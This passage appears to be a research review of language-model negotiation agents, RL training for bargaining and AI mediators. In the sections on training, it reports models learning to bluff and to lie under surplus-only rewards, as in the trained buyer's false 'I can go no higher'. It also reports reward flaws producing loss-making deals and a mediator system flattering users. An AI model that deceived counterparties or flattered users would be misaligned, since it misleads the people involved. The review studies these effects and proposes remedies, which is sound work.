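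The optimistic reply is that these comparisons should measure a weaker agent against having no agent, rather than against a stronger one. Many people accept the first salary they are offered or pay the listed price because they dislike haggling or don't know what is reasonable. A seller whose agent gets $2.68 less than the best model would have got may still be better off than one who never tries to sell the item.

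Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Agentic Inequality* that widely available agents could compare prices, negotiate and spot deceptive practices for people who now do without such help. If prices keep falling and additional intelligence brings diminishing returns, a cheap agent may be good enough for most purposes. But they identify three ways inequality could persist: some people will have no agent, some will have a worse one, and a large organization can run far more agents at once.

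*Repairing the Damage* (Busse, Israeli and Zettelmeyer, 2013) supports part of the optimistic case. In this field experiment, human callers telephoned car repair shops for quotes. Shops quoted women higher prices than men when callers seemed not to know the going rate, but the difference disappeared when callers named a price they expected to pay. A chatbot could supply that figure at almost no cost.

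However, the figure has to be a good one. Shops also quoted more to callers who named a higher expected price, so a chatbot that overestimated the cost of a repair could make its user pay more. In salary talks, the danger is a figure that is too low, and Born and colleagues found that women received lower figures than men. Even biased advice might lead a woman to ask for more than she would have on her own. It could then help both women and men while widening the gap between them. The audit had no group without advice, so it can't show whether that happens.

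The best direct evidence on AI help comes from Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*. They had 243 people, in groups of three, play the chip-trading game that Qian and colleagues had used. Each person played three games, each with a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An *advisor* proposed trades, a *coach* commented on the player's own proposals, and a *delegate* traded on the player's behalf. Players could decline the help at any turn.

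Groups gained significantly more in total only when they had the delegate. It also raised the surplus of players acting without help by 21.6%, because it proposed trades that were good for both sides. In this game, a strong agent on one side benefited the others rather than exploiting them. But when people chose their favorite kind of help, 44% picked the advisor and 19% the delegate. With the advisor or the coach, players often changed or ignored the model's suggestions, and much of the benefit disappeared.

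The chip game favors the optimistic view in two ways. Unlike haggling over a price, it offers many trades that make both sides better off. Everyone in a group also had access to the same model, so the experiment did not test a weaker agent against a stronger one. Project Deal did test this, and clients with the weaker agent paid more as buyers and received less as sellers. But it had no market in which people haggled for themselves, so it can't show whether Haiku's clients would have done better without an agent. Answering that would take an experiment in which some customers face a company's best agent with a weaker agent of their own and others face it alone.

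## Training a model to bargain

A company could train a smaller model to bargain if it doesn't want to pay for a leading one in every negotiation. Researchers usually do this in two stages. First they collect good negotiations, or have a capable model generate them, and fine-tune the smaller model to imitate them. Then they have the smaller model negotiate and train it further with reinforcement learning, using the value of each deal as the reward. The Facebook team used much the same method in 2017, with human dialogues as the examples to imitate.

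### From imitation to rewards

For the first stage, Bergemann and colleagues had copies of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, negotiate with each other. They turned each negotiation into training examples, one for every turn, in which the smaller model sees the conversation so far and learns to produce the next turn. Because the smaller model is only imitating, it can't find out whether a different move would have worked better.

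Most recent bargaining studies use a reinforcement learning algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model attempts the same negotiation several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose a model buys the bicycle from the earlier example four times. The seller would accept as little as 60, the model can pay up to 100, and its score is the share it captures of the 40 in between.

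| Attempt | Score | Difference from average | Divided by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at 76 | 0.60 | +0.35 | +1.53 |
| Buys at 88 | 0.30 | +0.05 | +0.22 |
| Buys at 96 | 0.10 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
| No deal | 0 | −0.25 | −1.09 |

The average score is 0.25. The algorithm makes the model more likely to write what it wrote in the first two attempts and less likely to write what it wrote in the last two. Limits on each adjustment keep the model from changing too abruptly. If all four attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from them.

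Training gives every word in an attempt the same credit, whether or not it helped. If the buyer that paid 76 had invented a rival offer, training would make it more likely to do so again, as well as to bid low.

### The Yale training experiment

Bergemann and colleagues trained two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned the models on the DeepSeek-R1 negotiations, then trained them with GRPO, using GPT-4.1 as the opponent and eight attempts at each negotiation. They tested the models against GPT-4.1 and against o3-mini, which neither model had faced in training. In this selection of the results, the figure against GPT-4.1 comes first, and surplus shares cover only completed deals.

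| | Before training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B buyer, surplus share | 22.4% / 11.2% | 40.8% / 36.1% | 20.4% / 11.6% |
| 14B seller, deal rate | 97.3% / 94.5% | 49.3% / 41.0% | 99.0% / 95.5% |
| 8B seller, losing deals where no good deal existed | 4.0% / 4.0% | 0.5% / 0.25% | 4.0% / 6.5% |

Fine-tuning roughly doubled the models' share of the surplus in most pairings. The models had apparently learned to scale their offers to an item's value. On the cheapest fifth of items, the 8B buyer's share against o3-mini rose from 1.8% to 31.5%. But fine-tuning also made most of the models close fewer deals. The exception was the 8B buyer, which had been so weak before fine-tuning that its deal rate against GPT-4.1 rose from 53.5% to 69.8%.

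If failed deals count as zero, the 8B buyer's share of the available surplus against GPT-4.1 rose from about 12% to 28% after training. The 14B seller's share fell from about 38% to at most 34%, because it lost half its sales.

Reinforcement learning then undid most of these changes, and Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward. A model could earn up to 1.5 points for using the commands correctly and bargaining consistently, plus its share of the surplus if it made a deal. A losing deal added nothing, the same as walking away. For example, if a seller's reservation price is 60 and the buyer's last offer is 50, accepting and refusing both earn 1.5 points. If the last offer is 61, accepting earns slightly more. Accepting the last offer therefore never scores worse than walking away, so the model has no reason to learn when to refuse. The consistency check didn't help, because it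 only penalized a model for accepting or proposing something worse than an offer already rejected.

This explains why deal rates recovered and why the 8B seller went back to selling at a loss. It doesn't fully explain the lost surplus, since better terms still earned a higher reward. After reinforcement learning, the 8B buyer took at most 20% of the available surplus against GPT-4.1, down from 28%. The reward's large weight on correct formatting may have contributed. Bergemann and colleagues describe the experiment as a pilot and suggest penalizing losing deals, using more varied opponents, and teaching a model to respect its limits before rewarding it for surplus.

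### A buyer rewarded for its savings

The reward in *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* does penalize losing deals. Its researchers trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to buy Amazon products, without a fine-tuning stage. For a completed deal, the score was

- score = (budget − price) / |budget − seller's cost|

Walking away scored zero. When the seller's cost exceeded the buyer's budget, any deal scored below zero. An offer above the budget ended the negotiation with a score of −1. The scoring is "verifiable" in that software can check it from the prices.

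The buyer trained against a seller that was an untrained copy of the same model, and software stopped the seller from selling below cost. Training lasted 60 rounds of 512 negotiations each. In the first 12 rounds, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. It then became so aggressive that many sellers walked away. From about round 20, it opened a little higher and closed more deals. After round 30, its opening offers fell again while its deal rate stayed near 90%. The researchers credit this last phase to more persuasive messages, although they didn't test the buyer without its messages.

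One product was a cologne with a list price of $70. The model, as the buyer, had $56 to spend, and the seller's cost was $23.24. Before training, the model offered $50, then disclosed its $56 maximum and paid that. After training, it offered $10, $25 and $30, wrote "I can go no higher," and got the cologne for $30.

The next table gives average scores on products the buyer hadn't seen in training. Where the paper reports two different scores for GPT-5.4, the table shows both.

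| Seller | Trained buyer | Same model before training | GPT-5.4 as buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, neutral | 0.77 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | −0.27 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-30B, begging | 0.70 | −0.02 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B, insulting | 0.50 | −0.16 | 0.13 or 0.23 |
| Qwen3-30B, refusing to move | 0.12 | −0.37 | 0.00 or 0.03 |

With the neutral seller, the trained buyer also outscored the far larger DeepSeek-V3.1 and Kimi K2, which scored 0.32 and 0.34 with reasoning on. None of the other models had been trained for this task, so the comparison shows the value of specialized training more than any advantage of small models.

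The test against GPT-5.4 is the best evidence that the buyer's skill carries over to other opponents, because the hostile sellers were all the training opponent with a new personality. The trained buyer reached a deal with GPT-5.4 in only 75% of negotiations, compared with 91% when GPT-5.4 was the buyer, but its better prices more than made up for the lost deals.

Begging lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 0.02, from 0.40 to 0.38, but lowered the trained buyer's by 0.07. These results barely support the researchers' claim that general models give in to begging out of "artificial empathy."

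### Training towards human preferences

A reward based on price treats the cheapest deal as the best one, but a shopper may prefer to pay more for the right camera. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tried to measure what people value in a buyer's bargaining. They showed 180 people pairs of negotiations between language models and asked which was better. They then fitted a score, MERIT, to the answers:

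- MERIT = 1.01 × surplus share + 0.88 × negotiation power + 1.10 × match

Negotiation power is the price reduction the buyer won, as a fraction of the gap between the opening price and the seller's cost. Match is how closely the description of the item bought resembles that of the item wanted. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, MERIT scored 0.80 at predicting people's choices, compared with 0.68 for profit alone.

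Suppose a buyer would pay up to $500 for a camera that cost the seller $400. The seller asks $550, they agree on $450, and the buyer gets exactly the camera it wanted. The surplus share is 0.5, negotiation power is 0.67 and match is 1, so MERIT is about 2.20. If the seller had opened at $700 and sold at the same $450, MERIT would be 2.35, although the buyer would be no better off. People may well be impressed by a big discount, but a model trained on this score could learn to value discounts from inflated prices.

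Oh and colleagues tested buyers in AgoraBench, a set of nine simulated markets. Some have a monopoly seller, payment by installments or a seller with a bad reputation, and some offer several products. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model, on negotiations that people had preferred, without using reinforcement learning. Against a DeepSeek-V3.2 seller, the deal rate in markets with several products rose from 65.3% to 93.1%, and the MERIT score rose from 0.99 to 1.46. With a single product, MERIT barely changed. Using MERIT as guidance in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 1.41 in both kinds of market, so most of the benefit didn't require changing the model.

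The preferred negotiations all came from markets that allowed deception, so the model may have learned to deceive as well as to bargain. Oh and colleagues report that allowing deception improved buyers' scores and substantially raised deal rates. But in their comparison, the market without deception had only one product, while some of the markets with deception had several. When both had one product, the average deal rate was 78% without deception and 79% with it.

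### Bluffing and needless toughness

The cologne buyer falsely claimed that it could go no higher than $30, when it had another $26 to spend. Its reward didn't depend on whether its messages were true, so any lie that lowered the price would have been rewarded. One transcript can't show whether training made such bluffs more common, but Miceli-Barone and colleagues measured how a similar reward affected honesty.

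Researchers trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer or a seller against an untrained copy, rewarding it only for its share of the surplus. GPT-5.2 then rated the trained model's honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for full openness. Trained buyers moved the price in their favor by 45% of the surplus, and their honesty rating fell by 0.35. Trained sellers moved it by 35% or 47%, depending on the algorithm, and their rating fell by as much as 0.72. Against the tougher of these sellers, buyers lost money on average because the average price was above their reservation price. A model from a different company also rated the trained models as less honest.

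When the researchers removed the messages, as they had with GPT-5.2, the trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. This suggests that the advantage had come from persuasion, honest or not. The trained seller kept its price advantage but closed only 2.5% of deals, down from 63%. Its gains came from aggressive offers, and the messages had apparently kept buyers from giving up.

The honesty ratings may partly reflect this aggression, although a negotiator that demands more than the other side can pay isn't necessarily lying. GPT-5.2's input included the offers as well as the messages. In one example, the trained and untrained models wrote almost the same bland pleasantries, but the trained model made much tougher offers.

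Some of the toughness was wasteful. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained one model in both roles against itself, it closed fewer deals than before, and joint gains fell by up to 14% of the available surplus. Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) saw a similar problem in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, where they trained several versions of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, using contracts with seven to ten terms. When they made the training adjustments to the smallest model ten times as large as usual, it sometimes kept making counteroffers until time ran out, without conceding anything. Most of its improvement was against GPT-5.6-Terra, a model related to the buyers it had trained with, rather than against Claude Sonnet 5, so a company that tested it only on GPT models would have overestimated its skill.

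It is less clear whether lying helps models get better deals. Zhu and colleagues found only a small advantage for liars in PieArena. In negotiations over several issues, telling one more lie per message than the opponent was associated with a share of the surplus 3.2 percentage points higher. Lying may not have caused the difference, because stronger models might both lie more in some situations and bargain better for other reasons, though the analysis adjusted for which models were playing. In the bidding contests in *Evolving Deception* (2026), models deceived more often when given explicit permission, but this didn't help them win. Reinforcement learning would still favor lying wherever it brought even a slight gain.

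The problem also occurs outside bargaining. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) studies when checkable rewards teach a model to make claims it can't support, and proposes a way to predict this before training. The experiments used small models on code, school mathematics and an artificial task, so the method may not work for negotiation.

A more direct remedy is to penalize deception. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to persuade a buyer to view a house. They measured deception by how far the conversation moved the buyer's beliefs about the house away from the truth. This measure captures misleading omissions as well as false statements.

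| Model | Task score | Deception |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| Fine-tuned on filtered dialogues | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Trained with a deception penalty | 0.40 | 0.11 |

The penalty reduced deception by 77.6%. Abdulhai and colleagues say that this involved no significant sacrifice in performance, but the task score was about a quarter lower than the standard model's. Fine-tuning on filtered dialogues halved deception with almost no loss of performance, which may suit a company that won't accept weaker sales better. Applying the penalty also requires knowing the truth about the house. A developer could supply the agent's real reservation price in the same way, but couldn't easily check a claim about a rival bidder or a client's deadline.

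### Rewards that count both sides

A surplus reward doesn't account for what the other side gets. In Tabacof and Joglekar's main experiment, the reward was the seller's own result. Training improved the results of the two larger sellers, which had 12 and 31 billion parameters, but around 90% of their gains came at the buyer's expense. The sellers did better mainly on terms such as price, and joint gains hardly changed.

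When the researchers tripled the size of the adjustments, the same two sellers improved by a similar amount or more, but only about half of the improvement came at the buyer's expense. Joint gains rose because the agreements included better trade-offs across issues. A selfish reward can therefore benefit both sides when there is something to trade. However, each seller was trained only once, so the difference between the two settings may not be reliable.

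Developers could also include the other side's result in the reward. *A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (2026) uses two measures of a group's outcome that could serve this purpose, the sum of everyone's payoffs and their product. Neither would suit an agent that haggles for a client over a single price. The sum is the same at any price both sides can accept, so it would give a model no reason to bargain for a better one. The product is Nash's standard of fairness, and a model rewarded for it would learn to split the difference even when it could get its client more.

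Such rewards make more sense when a negotiation covers several issues, or when the model isn't working for one side. *Learning to Negotiate* (2026) applies GRPO to conversations between models with different personas and rewards those that reach a solution both can accept. It aims to reconcile conflicting values, which is closer to a mediator's job than an agent's. For an agent, a developer could keep the client's surplus as the main reward and subtract points for deception and for failing to reach a deal when a good one was available. Both penalties would make the agent easier to deal with without requiring it to give up its client's money.

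## Models as mediators in live disputes

Unlike a negotiating agent, which tries to get good terms for its client, a mediator has no client and can't impose a settlement. It can only ask questions, make suggestions and choose when to do so. For *MedAIting with the Mediators*, Garcia Ayala, Wee and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 professional mediators in the United States and the United Arab Emirates about how they work. The mediators' work consists mainly of preparing each side, deciding when to speak, choosing what to say and closing the dispute.

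Before a session, these mediators talk to the parties to learn the facts, check that everyone is willing to take part and explain the process. In the session, they let people air their grievances and step in when tempers rise or talks stall. Most ask open questions to find out why a party wants something, and 13 of the 21 use private sessions, where they can ask whether a party could pay what it is offering. If the parties reach an agreement, the mediators help write it up. Several judged their success less by agreements than by whether the parties could talk civilly afterwards.

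### Preparing each side

Many mediators have no substantive talks with the parties before the first session. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, by Jamie Bergen and Sarit Kraus, cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34% had no such talks in civil cases and 61% had none in family cases.

Their system has four modules, all running on GPT-4o. The first talks with the user, moving from small talk to priorities, possible trades and the other side's point of view. The second estimates the user's preferences and mood. The third, a critic, reads each draft message and can reject it before the user sees it. The fourth writes a report for the human mediator who will run the joint session. The system has no information about the other parties' wishes, so it can interview everyone at the same time but can't spot trade-offs across issues.

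In the first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to a human mediator, for eight to ten minutes. They rated themselves on five-point scales before and after. An asterisk marks a change that was not statistically significant.

| | AI, before and after | Human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the mediator | 2.80 → 3.47 | 3.09 → 3.73 |
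| Confidence in a good outcome for everyone | 3.27 → 4.07 | 3.18 → 3.91 |
| Confidence in own negotiating | 3.53 → 3.87* | 2.91 → 3.82 |

The gains in trust and in confidence about the outcome were almost the same, though the groups were too small to rule out a real difference. The system was instructed not to mention being an AI unless the user asked, so the trust ratings may not apply to a mediator that says it is an AI. Neither kind of mediator made students feel significantly more ready to see the roommates' point of view.

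The system guessed the students' preferences more accurately than the human mediators did. Its root-mean-square error, which measures the typical size of errors and gives extra weight to large ones, was 0.61, compared with 0.95 for the humans.

However, the system praised or agreed with users too much (sycophancy). About 37% of its messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to it, students rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (by 0.20 points on average), while those who talked to a human rated them as less important (by 0.36). People who become more attached to every issue during preparation have less they are willing to trade. The critic had rejected only 2.6% of messages because each compliment seemed harmless on its own.

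Bergen and Kraus then told the system to challenge vague answers and made the critic stricter. In a second study with 22 students, affirmation fell to 17% of messages, but confidence in negotiating still rose significantly. Trust rose less than in the first study, and not significantly. The change was meant to make students more flexible, but the results don't show whether that happened. Neither study followed students into an actual negotiation, so it is unknown whether this preparation leads to better agreements.

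### Early tests on stored dialogues

The first studies of when and how a model should intervene used written disputes, in which nobody could reply to the mediator. In *Robots in the Middle* (2024), a language model and untrained people each chose a type of intervention and wrote a message to fit it. The model did better, but the people who judged the messages had no training in mediation either, and none were native English speakers. The paper warns that grammar and tone may have influenced their judgments too much.

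*Can LLMs Mediate Synchronous Dispute Dialogues?* (Hale, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) used 1,782 disputes from the KODIS collection. GPT-4 read each dispute one exchange at a time and rated the need for a mediator from 1 to 10. Its ratings averaged 5.51 in disputes that later ended in impasse and 3.16 in those that settled. They were also higher when participants reported being frustrated. Separately, 106 online raters each compared a model's intervention with an untrained person's in the same dispute, and 71 preferred the model's.

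The same researchers also ran 98 new disputes with an untrained human mediator in the chat. The mediators made little difference, as 81% of disputes settled when they spoke and 77% when they stayed silent. The researchers then had GPT-4o mark where it would have intervened. In the half of the disputes where the mediator's timing was closer to the model's, 11% ended in impasse, compared with 29% in the other half.

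This isn't good evidence that the model would have mediated well. A dispute so calm that neither the human nor the model chose to intervene counted as a perfect match, and calm disputes tend to settle anyway. A comparison of the messages' purposes is more convincing because it left out disputes in which the human never spoke. In that comparison, humans who acted more like the model also had fewer impasses. But they may simply have been better mediators in other ways, and the model never communicated with the disputants.

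### A live test with the jersey dispute

Hale and Gratch recruited 164 people in the United States to play the seller in the jersey dispute, with an AI mediator, a human mediator or no mediator. Another 50 people with no training served as the human mediators. GPT-4o always played the buyer, because the researchers wanted more disputes that needed a mediator. In KODIS, impasses typically happened when a seller answered an angry buyer with anger, but many human buyers never got angry.

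The two sides had to settle the refund (none, partial or full), whether each would remove its review of the other, and who would apologize. After eight messages, either could propose a final deal or walk away. Sellers received a base payment of $3.50 and could earn a bonus of up to $3, but they got no bonus if the dispute ended in impasse. Human mediators earned a larger bonus if the deal achieved more of the possible joint gains.

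The AI mediator consisted of two models. After each message from the buyer or seller, GPT-5-mini rated the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the rating was above 7, GPT-5 wrote a message. This kept the chat moving because GPT-5, the slower model, ran only when needed. The human mediators had the same list of reasons to intervene as the AI, and both kinds of mediator could see how many points each side had assigned to each issue.

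#### Calculating integrative potential

A mediator can find better trades in some disputes than in others. Hale and Gratch measured this with integrative potential, which is higher the more the two sides' priorities differ. With *B* and *S* for the buyer's and seller's lists of points:

- integrative potential = 1 − (B · S) / (|B| × |S|)

B · S is the sum of the two sides' points multiplied together on each issue. |B| is the square root of the sum of the buyer's squared points, and |S| is the same for the seller. The buyer in the experiment always had the priorities below. The average seller's points are rounded from the study, and the other seller, who cares mostly about reputation, is made up.

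| Issue | Buyer | Average seller | Reputation-minded seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refund | 57 | 39 | 10 |
| Buyer's review of the seller | 14 | 30 | 70 |
| Seller's review of the buyer | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Apologies | 13 | 15 | 10 |
| Integrative potential | | 0.08 | 0.59 |

For the average seller, B · S is 57 × 39 + 14 × 30 + 16 × 16 + 13 × 15, or 3,094. |B| is about 62.2 and |S| about 53.9, so the integrative potential is 1 − 3,094 / (62.2 × 53.9), or 0.08. If the two sides agree on a full refund and the removal of both reviews, with no apologies, the buyer gets 73 points. The average seller gets 30, for a joint total of 103, while the reputation-minded seller gets 70, for a joint total of 143.

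Real sellers' priorities varied widely, but a seller with average priorities had much the same priorities as the buyer, which left even a skilled mediator few trades to propose.

#### What the mediators achieved

| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Impasse rate | 47.3% | 58.0% | 54.2% |
| Mediator's messages per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
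| Opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 38% | 7% | – |

The differences in impasse rate were not statistically significant (p = .53). The groups were so small that the true impasse rate with AI mediators could plausibly be anywhere from 30 percentage points lower than with human mediators to 8 points higher.

The clearest effect was on emotion. GPT-4.1 scored the seller's messages for several emotions, and the researchers combined anger, fear and sadness into one measure of negative emotion, on a scale from 0 to 1. This measure averaged 0.24 just before the AI mediator's messages and 0.18 just after, a significant drop. It did not drop significantly around the human mediators' messages.

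To check whether anger fades after a heated moment even if nobody intervenes, Hale and Gratch had GPT-5-mini mark the points in the unmediated disputes where it would have stepped in. Negative emotion did not fall significantly after those points. The change in negative emotion differed significantly across the three groups (p = .01). Hale and Gratch conclude that the AI did better than the human mediators, but they don't report a test comparing only those two groups.

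Joy and compassion, combined in the same way, rose from 0.09 before the AI's messages to 0.14 after them. This increase did not differ significantly across the groups.

The evidence on joint gains is weaker. The AI's advantage over human mediators was larger in disputes with high integrative potential, but the result was not quite statistically significant (p = .056). It was significant for the seller's points alone (p = .04) but not for the buyer's. This analysis left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that an AI mediator produces better deals than no mediator. An impasse counted as zero points, so the AI's advantage could come from more agreements, better agreements or both.

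Judging by the mediators' messages, the AI might find better deals because it proposes specific terms. One human mediator told the parties that both "will have to make some compromises," whereas the AI suggested, for example, an apology from the buyer in return for the removal of the seller's review and a 20% store credit. Hale and Gratch point out that the AI often behaved like an evaluative mediator, even though its instructions were mainly facilitative. Testing whether its suggestions produced the gains would require an AI mediator that wasn't allowed to make suggestions.

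#### How the design affects the results

The AI buyer may have affected the results more than the mediators did. With human mediators, 58% of these disputes ended in impasse, compared with about 20% of the 98 earlier disputes, which used the same scenario but had human buyers. An AI mediator might also be unusually good at finding terms that another OpenAI model will accept. This would affect the agreements more than the emotion scores, which came only from the human sellers.

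The emotion scores also have problems. Hale and Gratch had people rate 50 of the sellers' messages and compared their ratings with GPT-4.1's. The correlation was moderate for anger (0.58) but close to zero for sadness (0.10) and fear (0.03), all of which counted as negative emotion. To score each message, GPT-4.1 was also given the conversation up to that point, including anything the mediator had just written, so a soothing message from the mediator could have led it to score the seller's reply as calmer.

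Both kinds of mediator knew what each side cared about, whereas a real mediator has to find this out from parties who may exaggerate their demands. The pre-mediation system could supply estimates, but they would contain errors, and no experiment has combined that system with either kind of mediator.

The sellers learned only after the dispute that the buyer, and in some cases the mediator, was an AI. People may respond differently to a calming message when they know a model wrote it.

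### Simulated disputes

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so many researchers have models play the disputants as well as the mediator. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simulation called AgentMediation. The researchers took 330 civil disputes from a database released by China's Supreme People's Court and ran more than 14,000 mediations, mostly with DeepSeek-V3 in every role. The parties state their claims, the mediator proposes a solution based on the facts, and they bargain over it for up to five rounds. A mediation succeeds if every party accepts the final solution.

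Chen and colleagues told either one party, chosen at random, or all the parties to adopt one of five styles of handling conflict.

| Style | Success rate, one party | Success rate, all parties |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 82% | 82% |
| Compromising | 95% | 99% |
| Collaborating | 93% | 99% |
| Accommodating | 88% | 97% |
| Avoiding | 54% | 37% |
| Competing | 29% | 11% |

Chen and colleagues point out that these results match theories from social science, such as the idea that groups of like-minded people become more extreme. But their instructions defined a competing party as one that puts its own interests first and often dominates others. A model that follows those instructions will reject more proposals, so the table may show little more than that DeepSeek-V3 did as instructed.

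When every party was accommodating, putting the others' interests first, 97% of mediations succeeded, but satisfaction averaged only 53 out of 100, compared with 59 when every party was compromising. This is consistent with people agreeing to keep the peace and then regretting it, and it is another reason not to judge a mediator by its settlement rate. However, a model produced the satisfaction scores, and they agreed only weakly with legal experts' ratings, which agreed just as weakly with one another.

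To check whether the simulation was realistic, legal experts compared 20 simulated mediations with human versions of the same cases. They usually saw no difference on most of the 18 points they considered. But experts had reconstructed the human versions rather than using transcripts, because real mediations are confidential. The comparison therefore shows only that the simulation resembles what lawyers think a mediation is like.

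As a mediator, DeepSeek-V3 was also weak on law. It named only 30% of the legal provisions that experts had listed for each case, or 36% with a legal search tool. These omissions would matter most for an evaluative mediator that tells parties what a court might decide.

AgentMediation had no disputes without a mediator, so its success rates don't show how much the mediator helped. Yun, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoCRATES*, ran every simulated dispute with and without one. They based 40 scenarios on real conflicts and kept only those in which the simulated parties failed to agree in three attempts on their own. A model then scored how close the parties were to agreement, from 0 to 1, and the researchers calculated

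- consensus gain = (score with mediator − score without) / (1 − score without)

If the parties reach 0.4 without a mediator and 0.6 with one, the mediator has closed a third of the remaining gap to 1. GPT-5.4-mini, the best of the eight models tested, closed 34.4% of the gap on average, while Qwen3-30B, the weakest, closed 15.7%. Unlike the mediators in the jersey experiment, these models couldn't see the parties' priorities. None was a leading model of 2026, so stronger ones might do better.

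Good timing did little by itself to improve results. Qwen3-30B and Solar-Pro-3 were the quickest to step in after the parties moved apart, but they had the lowest overall gains. Yun and colleagues found that these models intervened too often without changing much. This is another reason for caution about the stored-dialogue studies, which credited models for spotting the right moment to intervene.

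The average gain was also larger in disputes over transactions (41.3%) than in disputes within organizations (16.6%). The jersey dispute is a transaction, so results based on it may overstate how well a model would mediate between colleagues. Gains were 19 to 64 points lower when the parties were competing.

A single consensus score doesn't show which party moved. *ProMediConv* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tracks each party through four stages of willingness to settle, then averages the parties' progress within each case and across cases. This captures changes that a settlement rate would miss, but it can still hide pressure on one side. If one party advances three stages and the other none, the average is 1.5, the same as when one advances one stage and the other two.

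ProMediConv is based on 972 cases from Chinese books on mediation, which a language model turned into dialogues. It labels the mediator's messages with 11 strategies, most taken from Chinese manuals for mediators. Some are far from the facilitative style, such as asking a party's close friend to help, combining legal arguments with moral ones, or staying deliberately vague about who was right. A model that learned from these cases might be effective but unacceptable where people expect a mediator to leave the decision to them.

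Simulations like these let researchers compare mediators under identical conditions and find weaknesses before anyone relies on the mediators. They can't show whether people would feel heard or keep to the agreement a month later. The high impasse rate with GPT-4o as the buyer also suggests that simulated disputants may not behave like people. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) checked this by giving models personality profiles matched to those of human disputants, then comparing the two groups' language, anger and strategy.

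### Professional mediators and real cases

No published experiment appears to compare an AI mediator with trained professionals in a live dispute. Bergen and Kraus call the human mediators in their preparation study professionals but don't describe the mediators' training or experience, and that study stopped before the parties met. The mediators in the jersey experiment were untrained, and their disputes ended in impasse slightly more often than disputes with no mediator, so they are a weak baseline for judging an AI mediator.

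A 2025 Wolters Kluwer blog post, *AI can now resolve commercial disputes. Is the world ready?*, describes one practitioner's test of a model on 12 real, anonymized disputes that had been settled by negotiation. The model read the documents, estimated the chance of each possible outcome at trial and calculated the expected value (a 60% chance of winning $100,000 is worth $60,000 before legal costs). It then proposed a settlement for each dispute, and all 12 figures were within 10% of what the parties had agreed.

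The result is striking, but the practitioner had refined the prompts during testing and was developing a service based on them, and the post mentions no further test on new disputes. Predicting a settlement is also easier than getting people to accept one. The practitioner doubted that parties would take a number from an AI seriously, because a long day of mediation helps convince them that no better offer is coming.

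Companies are starting to offer AI mediators for small disputes, such as a withheld deposit or a missing refund, where a human mediator could cost more than the claim is worth. Dyspute.ai's mediator, Adri, questions each party in a private chat and then immediately proposes a settlement. Each party votes on the proposal and can see the other's vote, but not the other's private comments to Adri. They can then make counteroffers or wait for a revised proposal. A human mediator would usually let the parties talk for hours before proposing anything.

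The company's founder, Renee Jackson, said in MedAItion's *Meet Adri*, a 2026 interview, that the first version had no human involvement and that many testers wanted some. In the version launched in January 2026, a human mediator can read everything, including the private chats, and step in. When the interview took place, pilot programs were only beginning to produce data from real cases. No results from these pilots, or from any other field trial of an AI mediator, seem to be public.

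Of the 21 professionals Garcia Ayala and colleagues interviewed, 16 were interested in AI that could support a session without taking it over, for example by taking notes, listing each side's interests or suggesting questions when talks stalled. The researchers doubt that this would simply save work, because the mediator would have to supervise the assistant, explain its suggestions to the parties and sometimes overrule it.

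## Writing statements a divided group can accept

A mediator can go back and forth between two parties until both accept the same terms. This is impractical when fifty residents disagree about a new road, and few people could fairly combine even twenty written opinions. A language model can read all the opinions and draft a statement of common ground in seconds.

Most recent work on the idea starts from the Habermas Machine, a system that Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built at Google DeepMind. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024) reports their experiments with it, which involved 5,734 people in the UK. They named the system after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who debate under ideal conditions will come to agree.

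### How the Habermas Machine works

About five people consider a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. They never meet or write to each other. A round takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion, 65 words long on average.
2. A language model reads the opinions and drafts 16 candidate statements.
3. A second, smaller model predicts how each member would rank the 16 drafts, based on that member's opinion.
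4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The system repeats steps 2 to 4 to produce several winners.
5. The members rank these winners themselves, and the same voting rule picks one.
6. Each member privately criticizes the chosen statement. The system uses the criticisms to draft new candidates, and the members vote again.
7. The members choose between the original statement and the revised one.

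The cycle could continue, but the experiments stopped after one revision.

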